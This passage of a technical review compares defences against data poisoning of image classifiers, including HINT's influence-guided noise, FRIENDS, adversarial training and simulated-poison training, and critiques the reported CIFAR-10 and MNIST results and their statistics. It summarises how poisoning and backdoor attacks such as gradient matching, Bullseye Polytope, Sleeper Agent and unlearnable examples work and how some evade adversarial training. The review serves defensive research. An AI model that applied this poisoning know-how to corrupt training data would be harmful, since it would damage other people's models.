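They illustrate this with four MNIST digits that a trained model gets wrong, two of them clean and two poisoned by DeepConfuse. They show each digit beside its healthy noise, which is dark where HINT darkens the image and bright where it brightens it. Once they add the noise, the model gives each digit its correct class with high probability. In the two poisoned digits, the noise is negative where the attacker's changes do harm, so it appears to counteract them.

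Four chosen pictures illustrate the idea well but are weak evidence for it. They show the model's confidence in the altered image itself, while the formula concerns the loss on other images after further training. A change can lower that loss while making the model less confident in the altered image. In the three-point example, raising the $x$ of the clean point $(2,2)$ to 2.1 lowers the validation loss after retraining, but raises that point's own loss under the existing model from 0.056 to 0.101. An example that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so training on it doesn't change the model. The most useful change to a training image may therefore be one that makes the model fit it worse.

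The case for guided noise is stronger against class-wise patterns, which independent random noise tends to leave in place. HINT derives the noise on every image from one vector, the product of the inverse Hessian and the validation gradient. If a shared pattern has made the model perform worse on the trusted images, the noise can push against that pattern in the same direction on every image that contains it. This is an inference from the formula. Van and colleagues did not test HINT on class-wise patterns alone, though such patterns made up a quarter of the poison in their main experiment.

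### Accuracy under untargeted attack

For that experiment they mixed four untargeted attacks in equal parts: DeepConfuse, class-wise random patterns, and two kinds of adversarial perturbation. At a poison ratio of 0.4, the CIFAR-10 training set had 29,400 clean images and 19,600 poisoned ones, 4,900 from each attack. The attacker's perturbation budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST, five times for each setting, and ran the other defences with the default settings from their original papers. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

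| Dataset | ρ | No defence | HINT | ATDA | FRIENDS | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 92.54 | 92.67 | 90.97 | 89.37 | 86.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 91.67 | 92.08 | 89.92 | 88.53 | 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 83.51 | 91.94 | 90.00 | 88.90 | 86.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 80.02 | 91.20 | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.62 | 90.79 | 89.41 | 86.76 | 84.73 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 97.73 | 98.42 | 97.39 | 97.58 | 97.31 |
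| MNIST | 0.4 | 97.15 | 98.01 | 97.01 | 97.14 | 96.76 |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 96.64 | 96.87 | 96.46 | 96.58 | 96.19 |
| MNIST | 0.8 | 95.55 | 95.88 | 95.59 | 95.49 | 95.03 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 74.62 | 88.92 | 80.60 | 77.08 | 77.84 |

These results are the strongest evidence for HINT, which has the highest accuracy in all ten rows. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy falls by less than two points as the poison ratio rises from 0.2 to 1.0, while the undefended model's falls by 44 points. When every training image is poisoned, HINT cuts the error rate from 51% to 9%.

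HINT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than that of ATDA, the next best defence. This lead is modest but probably not due to chance variation across the five runs, since the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.21 points for HINT and at most 0.58 for ATDA. However, Van and colleagues reused one poisoned dataset for each poisoning ratio, so these deviations reflect the randomness of training and not the choice of images to poison.

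The results at lower poison ratios reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the quality of the defences. At ratios of 0.2 and 0.4, the undefended CIFAR-10 model is still above 91% accuracy. HINT improves on this by only 0.13 and 0.41 points, and all three rivals do worse than no defence. Untargeted attacks are generally weak unless they poison nearly all the training data, because a model can learn most of what it needs from a minority of clean images. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports accuracies of 88% to 91% for three such attacks when they poisoned 80% of the data, and 76% to 84% when they poisoned 95%.

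That may also explain why HINT performs so well at a ratio of 1.0. With $r = 0.5$, it adds noise to only half of the images, so 24,500 poisoned images enter training unchanged. But the undefended model reached 91.67% with 40% of its images poisoned. If the noise neutralises most of the poison in the noised half, the model should be able to learn from that half without being much affected by the rest, and 90.79% is about what one would expect.

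The MNIST results are harder to explain in this way. HINT's lead there is under one point at ratios up to 0.8, but at 1.0 HINT reaches 88.92%, more than eight points above ATDA and 14 above no defence. The defender's budget of 0.062 is double the attacker's on CIFAR-10 but only about a fifth of the attacker's on MNIST, so the noise could in principle erase the attacker's changes altogether on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. Something other than erasing the changes must account for those 14 points, and the experiment does not isolate it.

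The comparison between HINT and FRIENDS also doesn't isolate the effect of the noise's direction. The natural control would be to add random noise of the same size to the same selected images, but Van and colleagues don't report this test. FRIENDS includes random noise, but it adds noise to every image and combines it with a second component. The gap between FRIENDS and HINT could therefore come from the direction of the noise, the number of images changed, or HINT's use of the trusted set.

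It is also unclear whether mixing four attacks makes defence harder, as the HINT paper claims. The mixture does weaken EPIC, which needs poisons that stand out from their class. But each attack then covers at most a quarter of the data, and such attacks are weak when they cover only part of it. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), published the following year, introduced an attack designed for partial coverage. Poisoning 40%, 60% and 80% of CIFAR-10 with it reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 to 74.4%, 68.5% and 62.0%. With the mixture used to test HINT, undefended accuracy was 91.67%, 83.51% and 80.02% at the same ratios. Adversarial training, the family of defences that includes ATDA, raised accuracy only to between 63% and 66% against the newer attack at 80% poisoning. In the HINT experiment, ATDA reached 89.22% at that ratio. The set-ups differ, but a gap of more than 20 points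 suggests that the mixture was a fairly gentle test. How well HINT would perform against the newer attack is unknown.

### Success rates of targeted attacks

Van and colleagues tested targeted attacks only on CIFAR-10, with 490 poisons and five trials per attack. They used gradient matching and MetaPoison against networks trained from scratch, and Bullseye Polytope and feature collision against transfer learning. They made the poisons for every attack except MetaPoison, with a budget of 0.062. For MetaPoison they downloaded the original poisons, which had a budget of 0.031 and covered only two pairs of classes, with dogs altered to make a bird pass as a dog and frogs altered to make an aeroplane pass as a frog. The table gives the number of trials in which the attacker obtained the intended class.

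| Defence | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision | Total of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| ATDA | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| EPIC | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| FRIENDS | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| HINT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

HINT has the lowest or joint-lowest count in every column. Its test accuracy in these runs was never more than 0.7 points below the undefended model's, and it was higher in the two transfer attacks. Van and colleagues conclude that HINT significantly outperforms all the other defences.

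Five trials are too few to support that conclusion. Gradient matching succeeded in none of its five trials against HINT, but an attack with a true success rate of 45% would also fail all five about 5% of the time, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Zero successes in five trials therefore rules out only success rates above about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same holds for the zeros of FRIENDS and EPIC.

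Comparisons between defences are even weaker. In ten trials in total against Bullseye Polytope, the attacker succeeded once under HINT and three times under FRIENDS. Given four successes overall, two equally good defences would show a gap at least this large about half the time by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.52).

Pooling the four attacks helps, although it averages over quite different situations. The attacks succeeded against HINT 3 times in 20, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%. By the same test, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap is less than one in a million between HINT and the undefended model, and about 0.001 between HINT and ATDA, so both differences are almost certainly real. The gap from ATDA is not very surprising, since ATDA was designed with untargeted attacks in mind. The probability is 0.08 for EPIC, which is suggestive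 of a difference, and 0.45 for FRIENDS, which is no evidence of one.

Comparing the defences trial by trial would be more sensitive than comparing totals, since they seem to have faced the same attack trials, but it still would not separate HINT from FRIENDS. The totals don't show which trials each defence failed. In the best case for HINT, FRIENDS failed in the same three trials as HINT and in three more. If the defences were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. If the true attack success rates were 15% and 30%, as the totals suggest, showing the difference reliably would take about 120 trials for each defence. Schwarzschild and colleagues had set a standard of 100 trials per test two years before HINT was published, and Yang and colleagues had used 100 poisoned datasets for gradient matching.

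The gradient-matching column is also the least informative about whether guiding the noise helps. Liu and colleagues stopped that attack in every case with random noise alone, though with a larger budget, so a defence can score zero there without choosing the noise's direction well. Any benefit from guidance would have to show up in the transfer attacks, where 2 of 10 succeeded against HINT, compared with 5 against FRIENDS and 7 against EPIC. There is some reason to expect a benefit there, because in transfer learning the top-layer influence calculation covers everything the victim retrains.

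But the transfer experiment was odd. Van and colleagues pretrained the victim on 44,100 clean images and then retrained its top layers on the remaining 4,900, of which 490 were poisons. They give the poison ratio as 1%, which is right for the full dataset, but it was 10% in the retraining data. In both transfer attacks the poisons carry the label of the intended class, and a set of 4,900 images in ten classes has only about 490 images per class, so almost every image with the intended label would have been a poison. They describe the set-up as a worst case, partly because the pretraining and transfer images come from the same dataset. It is certainly hard, particularly for EPIC, which looks for images isolated within their class and would have had hardly any clean images in that class to compare the poisons with.

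This probably explains why EPIC looks so much worse here than in its own paper. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate in transfer learning from 86% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy. If the true rate in the HINT experiment were also 1%, four successes in five trials would be almost impossible, so the experiments must differ in some way that greatly affects EPIC. For MetaPoison, the published results agree. Liu and colleagues found that FRIENDS cut its success rate from 45% to 20%, and the one success in five trials under FRIENDS is also 20%.

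### What has followed since 2023

HINT appeared at ICDM, an IEEE data-mining conference, in late 2023. No independent group appears to have published a replication, and papers that have since proposed other defences have mostly compared them with older ones. *Mendata* (2023) used random noise, FRIENDS and EPIC as baselines and called a version of FRIENDS the state of the art against clean-label poisoning. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), which passes training images through a generative network to remove the poison, compares its method with FRIENDS, EPIC, JPEG compression and PureGen, an earlier purification method.

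That second comparison also gives new figures for two of HINT's rivals, FRIENDS and EPIC. With 1% of the data poisoned, *PUREVQ-GAN* reports that gradient matching never succeeded against FRIENDS and that Bullseye Polytope succeeded 8% of the time. In the HINT experiment, Bullseye Polytope beat FRIENDS in three of five trials. If the true rate were 8%, three or more successes in five trials would happen only about once in 220 tries, so the heavily poisoned transfer set is a better explanation than chance. HINT's apparent advantage over FRIENDS may therefore be limited to heavily poisoned transfer sets. EPIC did worse in the same comparison, with attack success between 10% and 42% and accuracy as low as 81.95%.

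*Robust Influence-based Training Methods for Noisy Brain MRI* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2024) is the only direct follow-up to HINT, and it is by the same researchers. It applies nearly the same method to brain scans with random noise in them and no attacker. The researchers used 3,064 images from 233 patients, showing three kinds of tumour. They added Gaussian or Rician noise to every training image and kept the validation images clean. (Rician noise, unlike Gaussian noise, does not average to zero.) The method differs from HINT in selecting the top 10% of images by harmful influence, where HINT ranks by the absolute size of the influence, and in adding the guided noise once, after ten warm-up epochs.

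Guided noise had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons, between 89.5% and 90.7%. That was 1.8 to 3.0 points higher than ordinary training, and 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than a method that used the influence scores to give harmful images up to twice the weight. But over five trials the standard deviations ran from 0.8 to 3.4 points, and the ranges of guided noise and ordinary training overlap in every comparison. Four results in the same direction are mildly encouraging, but they are not independent, because all four use the same dataset and each kind of training noise was used in two of them.

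The pictures from this study are more persuasive than the MNIST digits. The dataset includes an outline of each tumour, and in the examples shown the brightest part of the guided noise falls on the tumour, although the method had no access to the outlines. This fits the idea that influence picks out the parts of an image that matter for its class. These scans contained no changes by an attacker, so they can't show whether influence picks those out too.

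## The case for noise on every training image

HINT needs a trusted validation set and, at its usual setting, leaves half of the training images unchanged. FRIENDS and adversarial training need no such set and change every image. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) explain that a defender might not want to rely on trusted data because, once an attacker has breached the data pipeline, there may be no way to know which images are clean. They also point out that a defender can detect an untargeted attack from poor accuracy and react to it, but a targeted attack gives no such warning. A defence against targeted attacks therefore has to run all the time, without being adjusted to the particular attack.

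### Noise that leaves predictions alone

FRIENDS builds on the finding that effective poisons lie in small regions of sharply higher training loss, which Liu and colleagues traced to how an attacker matches gradients. They measured the mismatch between the gradient of a training image and that of the mislabelled target as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. When they plotted this mismatch for small changes to a training image, they found valleys where it was low. Only some images have a valley within the attacker's budget, and only those can become effective poisons.

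A small change can turn an image's gradient that far only where the loss surface is very uneven. In the plots, the change that best matched the target's gradient also put the image in one of the high-loss regions. As training lowers the loss there, the model learns the attacker's change. Liu and colleagues concluded that a defender should push images out of these regions without spoiling them for ordinary learning.

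Their friendly noise is the largest change to an image that has little effect on the model's output. For each training image $x_i$ they solve

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \beta}\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$ measures how far one such list is from another. With two classes, moving from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04, while moving to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.51. The second term rewards large noise, and $\lambda$ sets how much.

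A simplified version of the problem shows what the solution looks like. Suppose that each pixel affects the prediction independently, so that for small noise the divergence is about $\tfrac12\sum_j a_j\delta_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the model's sensitivity to pixel $j$. The derivative of the objective with respect to $\delta_j$ is then

$$\delta_j\left(a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

Gradient descent pushes a pixel's noise outwards to the limit $\beta$ if the pixel's sensitivity is below $\lambda/\|\delta\|_2$, and shrinks the noise to zero if the sensitivity is above that threshold. This matches Liu and colleagues' empirical finding that friendly noise changes some pixels by the maximum amount and leaves most of the others alone. The noise has to start from small random values because the derivative gives no direction for a pixel whose noise is exactly zero.

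The same calculation shows that friendly noise avoids the pixels to which the model is most sensitive, and an attacker who wants to change a gradient has good reason to use those pixels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that friendly noise does not affect the attacker's changes there, so they also add random noise $\nu_i$, which reaches every pixel. The model trains on $x_i + \delta_i + \nu_i$, where $\delta_i$ stays fixed and $\nu_i$ is new at every step. Training with fresh noise lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood of each image, so a narrow spike in the loss at one point in that neighbourhood has less effect on training.

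The friendly noise shouldn't be computed too early, because a model that has hardly trained has no meaningful predictions to preserve, or too late, because the attack may already have taken effect. Liu and colleagues computed it once, after five epochs, and used only random noise until then. They limited each component to 16 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.062, so the two together can move a pixel by up to twice HINT's budget. Friendly noise made with AlexNet or LeNet, which are smaller and much older networks, protected a ResNet-18 from gradient matching in every trial, and test accuracy was within 0.3 points of the result with noise made on ResNet-18 itself.

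### How well FRIENDS protects

Liu and colleagues tested FRIENDS on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The random component was Bernoulli noise, which moves each pixel value up or down by the full 16. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Victim's training | No defence | FRIENDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, ξ = 0.031 | From scratch | 50 | 0 |
| Gradient matching, ξ = 0.062 | From scratch | 75 | 0 |
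| MetaPoison | From scratch | 45 | 20 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100 | 35 |
| Feature collision | Transfer | 100 | 30 |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 83.48 | 21.52 |

The results for gradient matching are convincing. The attack failed on all 20 poisoned datasets under FRIENDS, so its true success rate is probably below 14%, compared with 75% without a defence. Of the ten or so other settings and defences in the comparison, only EPIC and the strongest setting of a method that trains on simulated poisons also reached zero.

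The MetaPoison result is less clear. The defended model was trained with random crops and flips and the undefended model was not, which is why test accuracy was higher with the defence (90.82%, against 87.61%). Crops and flips weaken some attacks on their own, so FRIENDS may not account for all of the fall in attack success from 45% to 20%. If there were 20 trials, as for gradient matching, the fall was from 9 successes to 4, which could also easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.18).

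FRIENDS works less well in transfer learning, where about a third of the attacks still succeeded. This may partly explain the HINT experiment, in which Bullseye Polytope succeeded against FRIENDS in three of five trials. If the true rate were 35%, three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time. *PUREVQ-GAN* reports a much lower rate of 8%, but in a fine-tuning experiment where the attack succeeded only 46% of the time without any defence. The heavy poisoning of Van and colleagues' transfer set is therefore not the only possible reason for FRIENDS' poor result in the HINT experiment.

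Transfer learning also exposes a possible flaw in the procedure. Liu and colleagues reinitialised the last layer and computed the friendly noise before any retraining, reasoning that the feature extractor was already trained. If they computed it with the new last layer in place, the noise preserved the outputs of a random classifier, which are unrelated to the correct classes. This would help explain why test accuracy fell by almost 13 points, compared with about 2 points when they trained from scratch.

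Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack, was tested more thoroughly than the others, with 24 poisoned datasets and 1,000 target images for each. FRIENDS cut the attack's success rate by about three quarters. EPIC, at a more aggressive setting, reduced it further, to 9.10%, but lost more accuracy. The type of random noise mattered, as the attack succeeded 34.53% of the time when FRIENDS used uniform noise instead of Bernoulli noise.

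### How much random noise can do alone

Liu and colleagues tested random noise against gradient matching as part of a larger experiment on the components of FRIENDS. When they tested a component alone, they doubled its limit to 32 so that it could use the whole noise budget. Success rates and test accuracies are in per cent.

| Noise | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 93.50 |
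| Friendly only | 10 | 91.73 |
| Gaussian only | 0 | 89.46 |
| Bernoulli only | 5 | 89.31 |
| Uniform only | 0 | 91.61 |
| Friendly and Gaussian | 0 | 91.50 |
| Friendly and Bernoulli | 0 | 91.52 |
| Friendly and uniform | 5 | 91.91 |

Uniform noise alone did as well as the best versions of the full method. The paper argues that random noise alone reduces accuracy too much, but it cites only Gaussian and Bernoulli noise, which reduced accuracy by more than 4 points. It does not discuss uniform noise, which reduced accuracy by less than 2 points.

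The gap between the kinds of random noise probably has more to do with size than with shape. Bernoulli noise at 32 moves every pixel value by 32. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 32 has the same root-mean-square size and gives almost the same test accuracy. Uniform noise between −32 and 32 has a root-mean-square size of only $32/\sqrt{3}$, or about 18.5. That is slightly above the 16 of the full method's Bernoulli component and below the 22.6 that the method can reach when friendly noise is at its limit on every pixel.

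The missing experiment is therefore a test of random noise at 16 without friendly noise. If Bernoulli noise at that level also stopped gradient matching, friendly noise would add only computation in this setting. Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that small uniform noise cannot break the poisons effectively, but they give no success rate for it.

Plain random noise is not enough in transfer learning, though. Geiping and colleagues added Bernoulli noise of 16 to images poisoned by Bullseye Polytope and retrained only the last layer. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 100% without a defence. FRIENDS, which adds friendly noise to the same amount of Bernoulli noise, reduced the rate to 35% in a similar set-up. These results come from two different papers, but they are the best evidence that friendly noise helps in a way that random noise does not. The improvement may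 still come only from adding more noise, since nobody tried random noise of the same total size.

The two settings plausibly differ because of what the attacker knows. Gradient matching requires the attacker to predict the gradients of a network that has not been trained yet, and the match is fragile. Bullseye Polytope places a group of poisons around the target in a feature space that the attacker knows exactly. Random noise moves each poison's features a little, but the centre of the group may stay where it was.

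### Training on the worst version of each image

Adversarial training began as a defence against attacks on finished models, in which someone slightly changes a test image so that the model gets it wrong. The defender prepares the model by making such changes to the training images. For each image, the training program searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, then updates the model to classify the changed image correctly:

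$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\beta}\ \ell(x_i+\delta,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk, while ordinary training minimises the natural risk, which is the average loss on unaltered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the program takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the permitted range after each one.

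Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed why this should also work against untargeted poisoning, or delusive attacks, as they call the clean-label kind. Let $x$ be an original image and $\hat x$ its poisoned version. The attacker has moved the image by at most $\xi$ and kept its label. If the defender's budget $\beta$ is at least $\xi$, then $x$ is one of the images that the defender searches around $\hat x$, so the loss on $x$ can't exceed the largest loss found there:

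$$\ell(x, y;\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\beta}\ \ell(\hat x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

Averaging over all images shows that the natural risk on clean data is at most the adversarial risk on poisoned data. Adversarial training therefore lowers an upper bound on the natural risk. The argument holds for any classifier, any poison ratio and any way of choosing the changes, and the defender needs no clean images.

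In the three-point example, the attacker moved the $x$ of one point from 2 to 1, so $\xi = 1$, and ordinary training gave a slope of $7/6$ instead of 1. Adversarial training with $\beta = 1$ gives a slope of exactly 1, without using the trusted point. But the adversarial risk at that slope is 1.0, while the natural risk on the original three points is zero, so the bound is true but too loose to show much about how good the model is.

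The theorem guarantees even less against a targeted attack, because it limits the average loss, and the loss on one chosen image can be high while the average stays low. If a model misclassifies one more image out of 10,000, its test accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. The argument suits untargeted attacks because they have to raise the average loss.

The theorem's guarantee may not hold in a real training run for two further reasons. The search for the worst change may miss it, which would make the computed risk too low to serve as a bound. Low adversarial risk on the training images also may not carry over to new ones. Tao and colleagues list both as limitations and suggest replacing the search with certified training methods.

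### Why worst-case noise removes the attacker's advantage

Tao and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does in a simple model of the data. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature, which averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and $d$ weak features, which average only $+\eta$ and $-\eta$. Every feature varies around its average with standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but thousands of them together are a good guide to the class. They are also easy to tamper with, since an attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average.

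With $\eta = 0.01$, the value in the paper's illustration, and 10,000 weak features, the best classifier for clean data weights each feature by its average and is right 92.1% of the time. If the attacker reverses the weak features in the training data, ordinary training gives them the wrong sign. They then exactly cancel out the strong feature on clean test data, and accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level. Adversarial training with the same budget gives no weight to any feature that an attacker with that budget could reverse, so the classifier relies on the strong feature alone and reaches 84.1%.

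The attacker can also lower accuracy by strengthening the weak features. If the attacker triples their averages, ordinary training relies on them too heavily and accuracy falls to 89.7%. Adversarial training discounts every feature by the budget, which returns the tripled features to their original strength and restores accuracy to 92.1%.

When the attacker has reversed the weak features, adversarial training loses 8 points of accuracy because it discards information that would have been useful without an attack. Real networks show a similar loss. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every image poisoned and a budget of 0.031 for both attacker and defender. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with uniform random noise of the same budget for comparison.

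| Attack | Ordinary training | Uniform noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Towards another class, image by image | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Towards the correct class, image by image | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| Towards another class, one pattern per class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| Towards the correct class, one pattern per class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
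| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

Adversarial training on poisoned data reaches nearly the same accuracy as on clean data, and sometimes slightly higher. Random noise of the same size hardly helps. Its best result is against random class-wise patterns, where the model still misclassifies almost three quarters of the test images. Noise of 32, the size used in the gradient-matching experiment, might do better, since this test used only 8.

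These attacks are also much more damaging than the mixture that Van and colleagues used to test HINT, which is further evidence that the mixture was an easy test. With every image poisoned, undefended accuracy was 48.62% under the mixture but below 16% under five of these six attacks. ATDA, Van and colleagues' name for Tao and colleagues' method, reached 89.41% in the HINT experiment. That is more than it achieves here even on clean data, which suggests that they ran it with a smaller budget. A typical setting in the original work limits the Euclidean length of the change to an image to 0.5, whereas changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.031 gives a length of about 1.7. If Van and colleagues used the 0.5 limit, the theorem did not cover the attacks they tested.

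The defence can still work when its budget is smaller than the attacker's. Tao and colleagues varied the defender's budget against attacks of length 0.5 and found that the best values were about 0.4 for the two non-random class-wise attacks, 0.25 for the two image-by-image attacks and 0.1 for random class-wise patterns. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also describes poisons as fragile under adversarial training, even when the defender has the smaller budget.

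### Attacks on adversarial training

Attackers soon began to design poisons against adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) introduced one that makes adversarial training ineffective, even when the victim uses a different training algorithm from the one used to make the poisons. The theorem still bounds the natural risk by the adversarial risk, but the attacker can change the data so that no training run brings the adversarial risk down very far.

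Much of this work now uses the term "unlearnable examples" for images that people alter before publishing so that nobody can usefully train on them. This is untargeted poisoning, but the person adding the noise is often protecting their own pictures. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), two methods aimed at adversarial training, REM and SEM, work only when the defender's budget is less than half the attacker's. The paper's own method, MI-UE, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 45.55% under adversarial training at one of the budgets tested.

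*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a milder result. Adversarial training reached 74.5% accuracy on its poisons, 21.5 points below a model trained on the original images. Part of that gap comes from adversarial training itself, which lowered accuracy by more than 9 points in Tao and colleagues' experiments even without an attack. The drop can be far greater on larger datasets. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), adversarial training on clean ImageNet data lowered validation accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%.

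Worst-case noise remains a good defence against the untargeted attacks of 2021, but the newer attacks can reduce a model's accuracy to a level few people would accept.

### Training on simulated poisons

Ordinary adversarial training gives mixed results against targeted attacks. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of gradient matching only from 75% to 60%. Their model kept 92.03% accuracy, so they presumably used a small budget. With a budget of 0.031, Geiping and colleagues cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 5% in transfer learning, but accuracy fell to 77.80%. Adversarial training protects the model from changes to the image it is classifying, while a targeted attacker uses training images to change the prediction for a different image.

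Geiping and colleagues therefore replaced the worst-case change with a simulated poisoning attack. For each small batch of training images, their program does the following:

1. Split the batch at random, so that each image has a probability $s$ of going into the poison group. The rest are stand-in targets.
2. Choose a wrong class for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
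3. Run a short version of a real attack, such as gradient matching, changing the poison group so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong class.
4. Put the two groups back together with their correct labels, and update the model on the result.

The attacker needs a copy of the victim's model, or a guess at it, but here the program attacks the model it is training, so five optimisation steps are enough. The original gradient-matching attack uses 250. The defender doesn't know the real target, so the program keeps choosing new stand-in targets. With $s = 0.75$, it changes about three quarters of the images in each batch, and over a training run it changes practically every image at least once.

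Van and colleagues turned Koh and Liang's attack into a defence by reversing its sign. Geiping and colleagues argue more generally that any method that approximates the attacker's two-level problem can also serve the defender, because both change the same training images. Some familiar techniques are special cases of this approach. Mixup, for example, which blends pairs of training images, is the case where the simulated attacker overlays a faint copy of the target on a poison.

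At $s = 0.75$, the success rate of gradient matching against a network trained from scratch fell from 90% to 0% in 20 trials. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope fell from 100% to 10% and feature collision from 100% to 15% when the program simulated the same attack it faced. Simulating gradient matching instead brought both to 0%, so the defender doesn't seem to need to guess the right attack. Where possible, the attackers in these tests knew about the defence and made their poisons with a model trained the same way.

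The protection depends heavily on $s$. In a comparison of defences against Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials at $s = 0.25$, 70% at $s = 0.5$ and 10% at $s = 0.75$. Liu and colleagues tested the method against gradient matching with longer training and found attack success rates of 15%, 10% and 0% at the same settings. A milder setting is therefore enough against gradient matching but nearly useless against Bullseye Polytope.

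Geiping and colleagues also examined the features of poisons and targets. In the defended model, poisons made with Bullseye Polytope no longer cluster around the target, and the model assigns the target's correct class to those that do come close, despite their training labels. Much of this protection lies in the lower layers. When a victim took a feature extractor trained on simulated poisons and retrained the last layer in the ordinary way, Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 20% of the time.

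### Removing the attacker's changes

Several later defences also process every image, but aim to remove the attacker's changes instead of masking them with noise. *ECLIPSE* (2024) defends against untargeted poisons using a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from Gaussian noise. It needs very few clean images to train that network. An extra step removes leftover poison, because Gaussian noise destroys some poisons more easily than others, which is consistent with the mixed results of random noise elsewhere.

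*PUREVQ-GAN* needs no clean images, because its purifying network trains on the poisoned dataset. The network converts each image into an 8×8 grid of vectors, replaces every vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones and rebuilds the image from these. This replacement usually removes small changes made by an attacker. In the paper's tests, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded. Narcissus, a backdoor attack, succeeded 1.64% of the time, compared with 8.32% under FRIENDS and 43.95% without a defence.

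Plain JPEG compression did almost as well in the same tests. Gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded against it, and Narcissus succeeded 1.78% of the time, with test accuracy between 90% and 93%. (The paper's reference list credits FRIENDS and EPIC to unrelated works, so it is hard to tell which versions it tested.) If the result holds up, researchers need to show that elaborate noise improves on JPEG compression, just as they need to show that friendly noise improves on uniform noise.

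Trusted data are also still in use. Like HINT, *SAGE* (2026) relies on a set of images that someone has checked, and it cleans a poisoned training set by similarity to those images.

### Three directions of noise on the same data

Friendly noise leaves the prediction for an image unchanged, worst-case noise raises the loss on that image, and HINT's noise lowers the loss on the trusted images. In the three-point example, suppose that each defence moves every $x$ by 0.1, the maximum allowed. The correct slope is 1.

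| Noise | (1,1), clean | (2,2), clean | (1,2), poison | Slope | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.167 | 0.0139 |
| Random, new at each step | 1 ± 0.1 | 2 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0.1 | 1.161 | 0.0129 |
| Worst-case | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.104 | 0.0054 |
| Influence-guided | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.098 | 0.0048 |

The table has no row for friendly noise because the model has only one input, so any change to $x$ changes the prediction. An image has thousands of inputs, so there are far more ways to add noise without changing the prediction.

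Worst-case noise and influence-guided noise move the clean points in the same direction but move the poison in opposite directions. The model predicts too low a value for the poison, so lowering its $x$ raises the loss. Worst-case noise therefore moves the poison further from its position before the attack, while HINT moves it back. The two defences still produce nearly the same slope because the clean points outweigh the poison, so most of the benefit of the trusted point in this example is available without it. With a budget as large as the attacker's, adversarial training recovers the correct slope exactly.

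The defences also make different assumptions. Adversarial training assumes that the labels are correct, which holds for clean-label poisons. HINT assumes that the validation images are clean and similar enough to the images that matter. FRIENDS uses no labels when it computes friendly noise, but it assumes that the model's predictions after five epochs are worth preserving. That is reasonable for a targeted attack, which leaves almost all predictions correct, but doubtful for class-wise patterns, which a network can learn very quickly. Once the model relies on a pattern, its predictions are sensitive to the pixels that carry it, so friendly noise will avoid those pixels.

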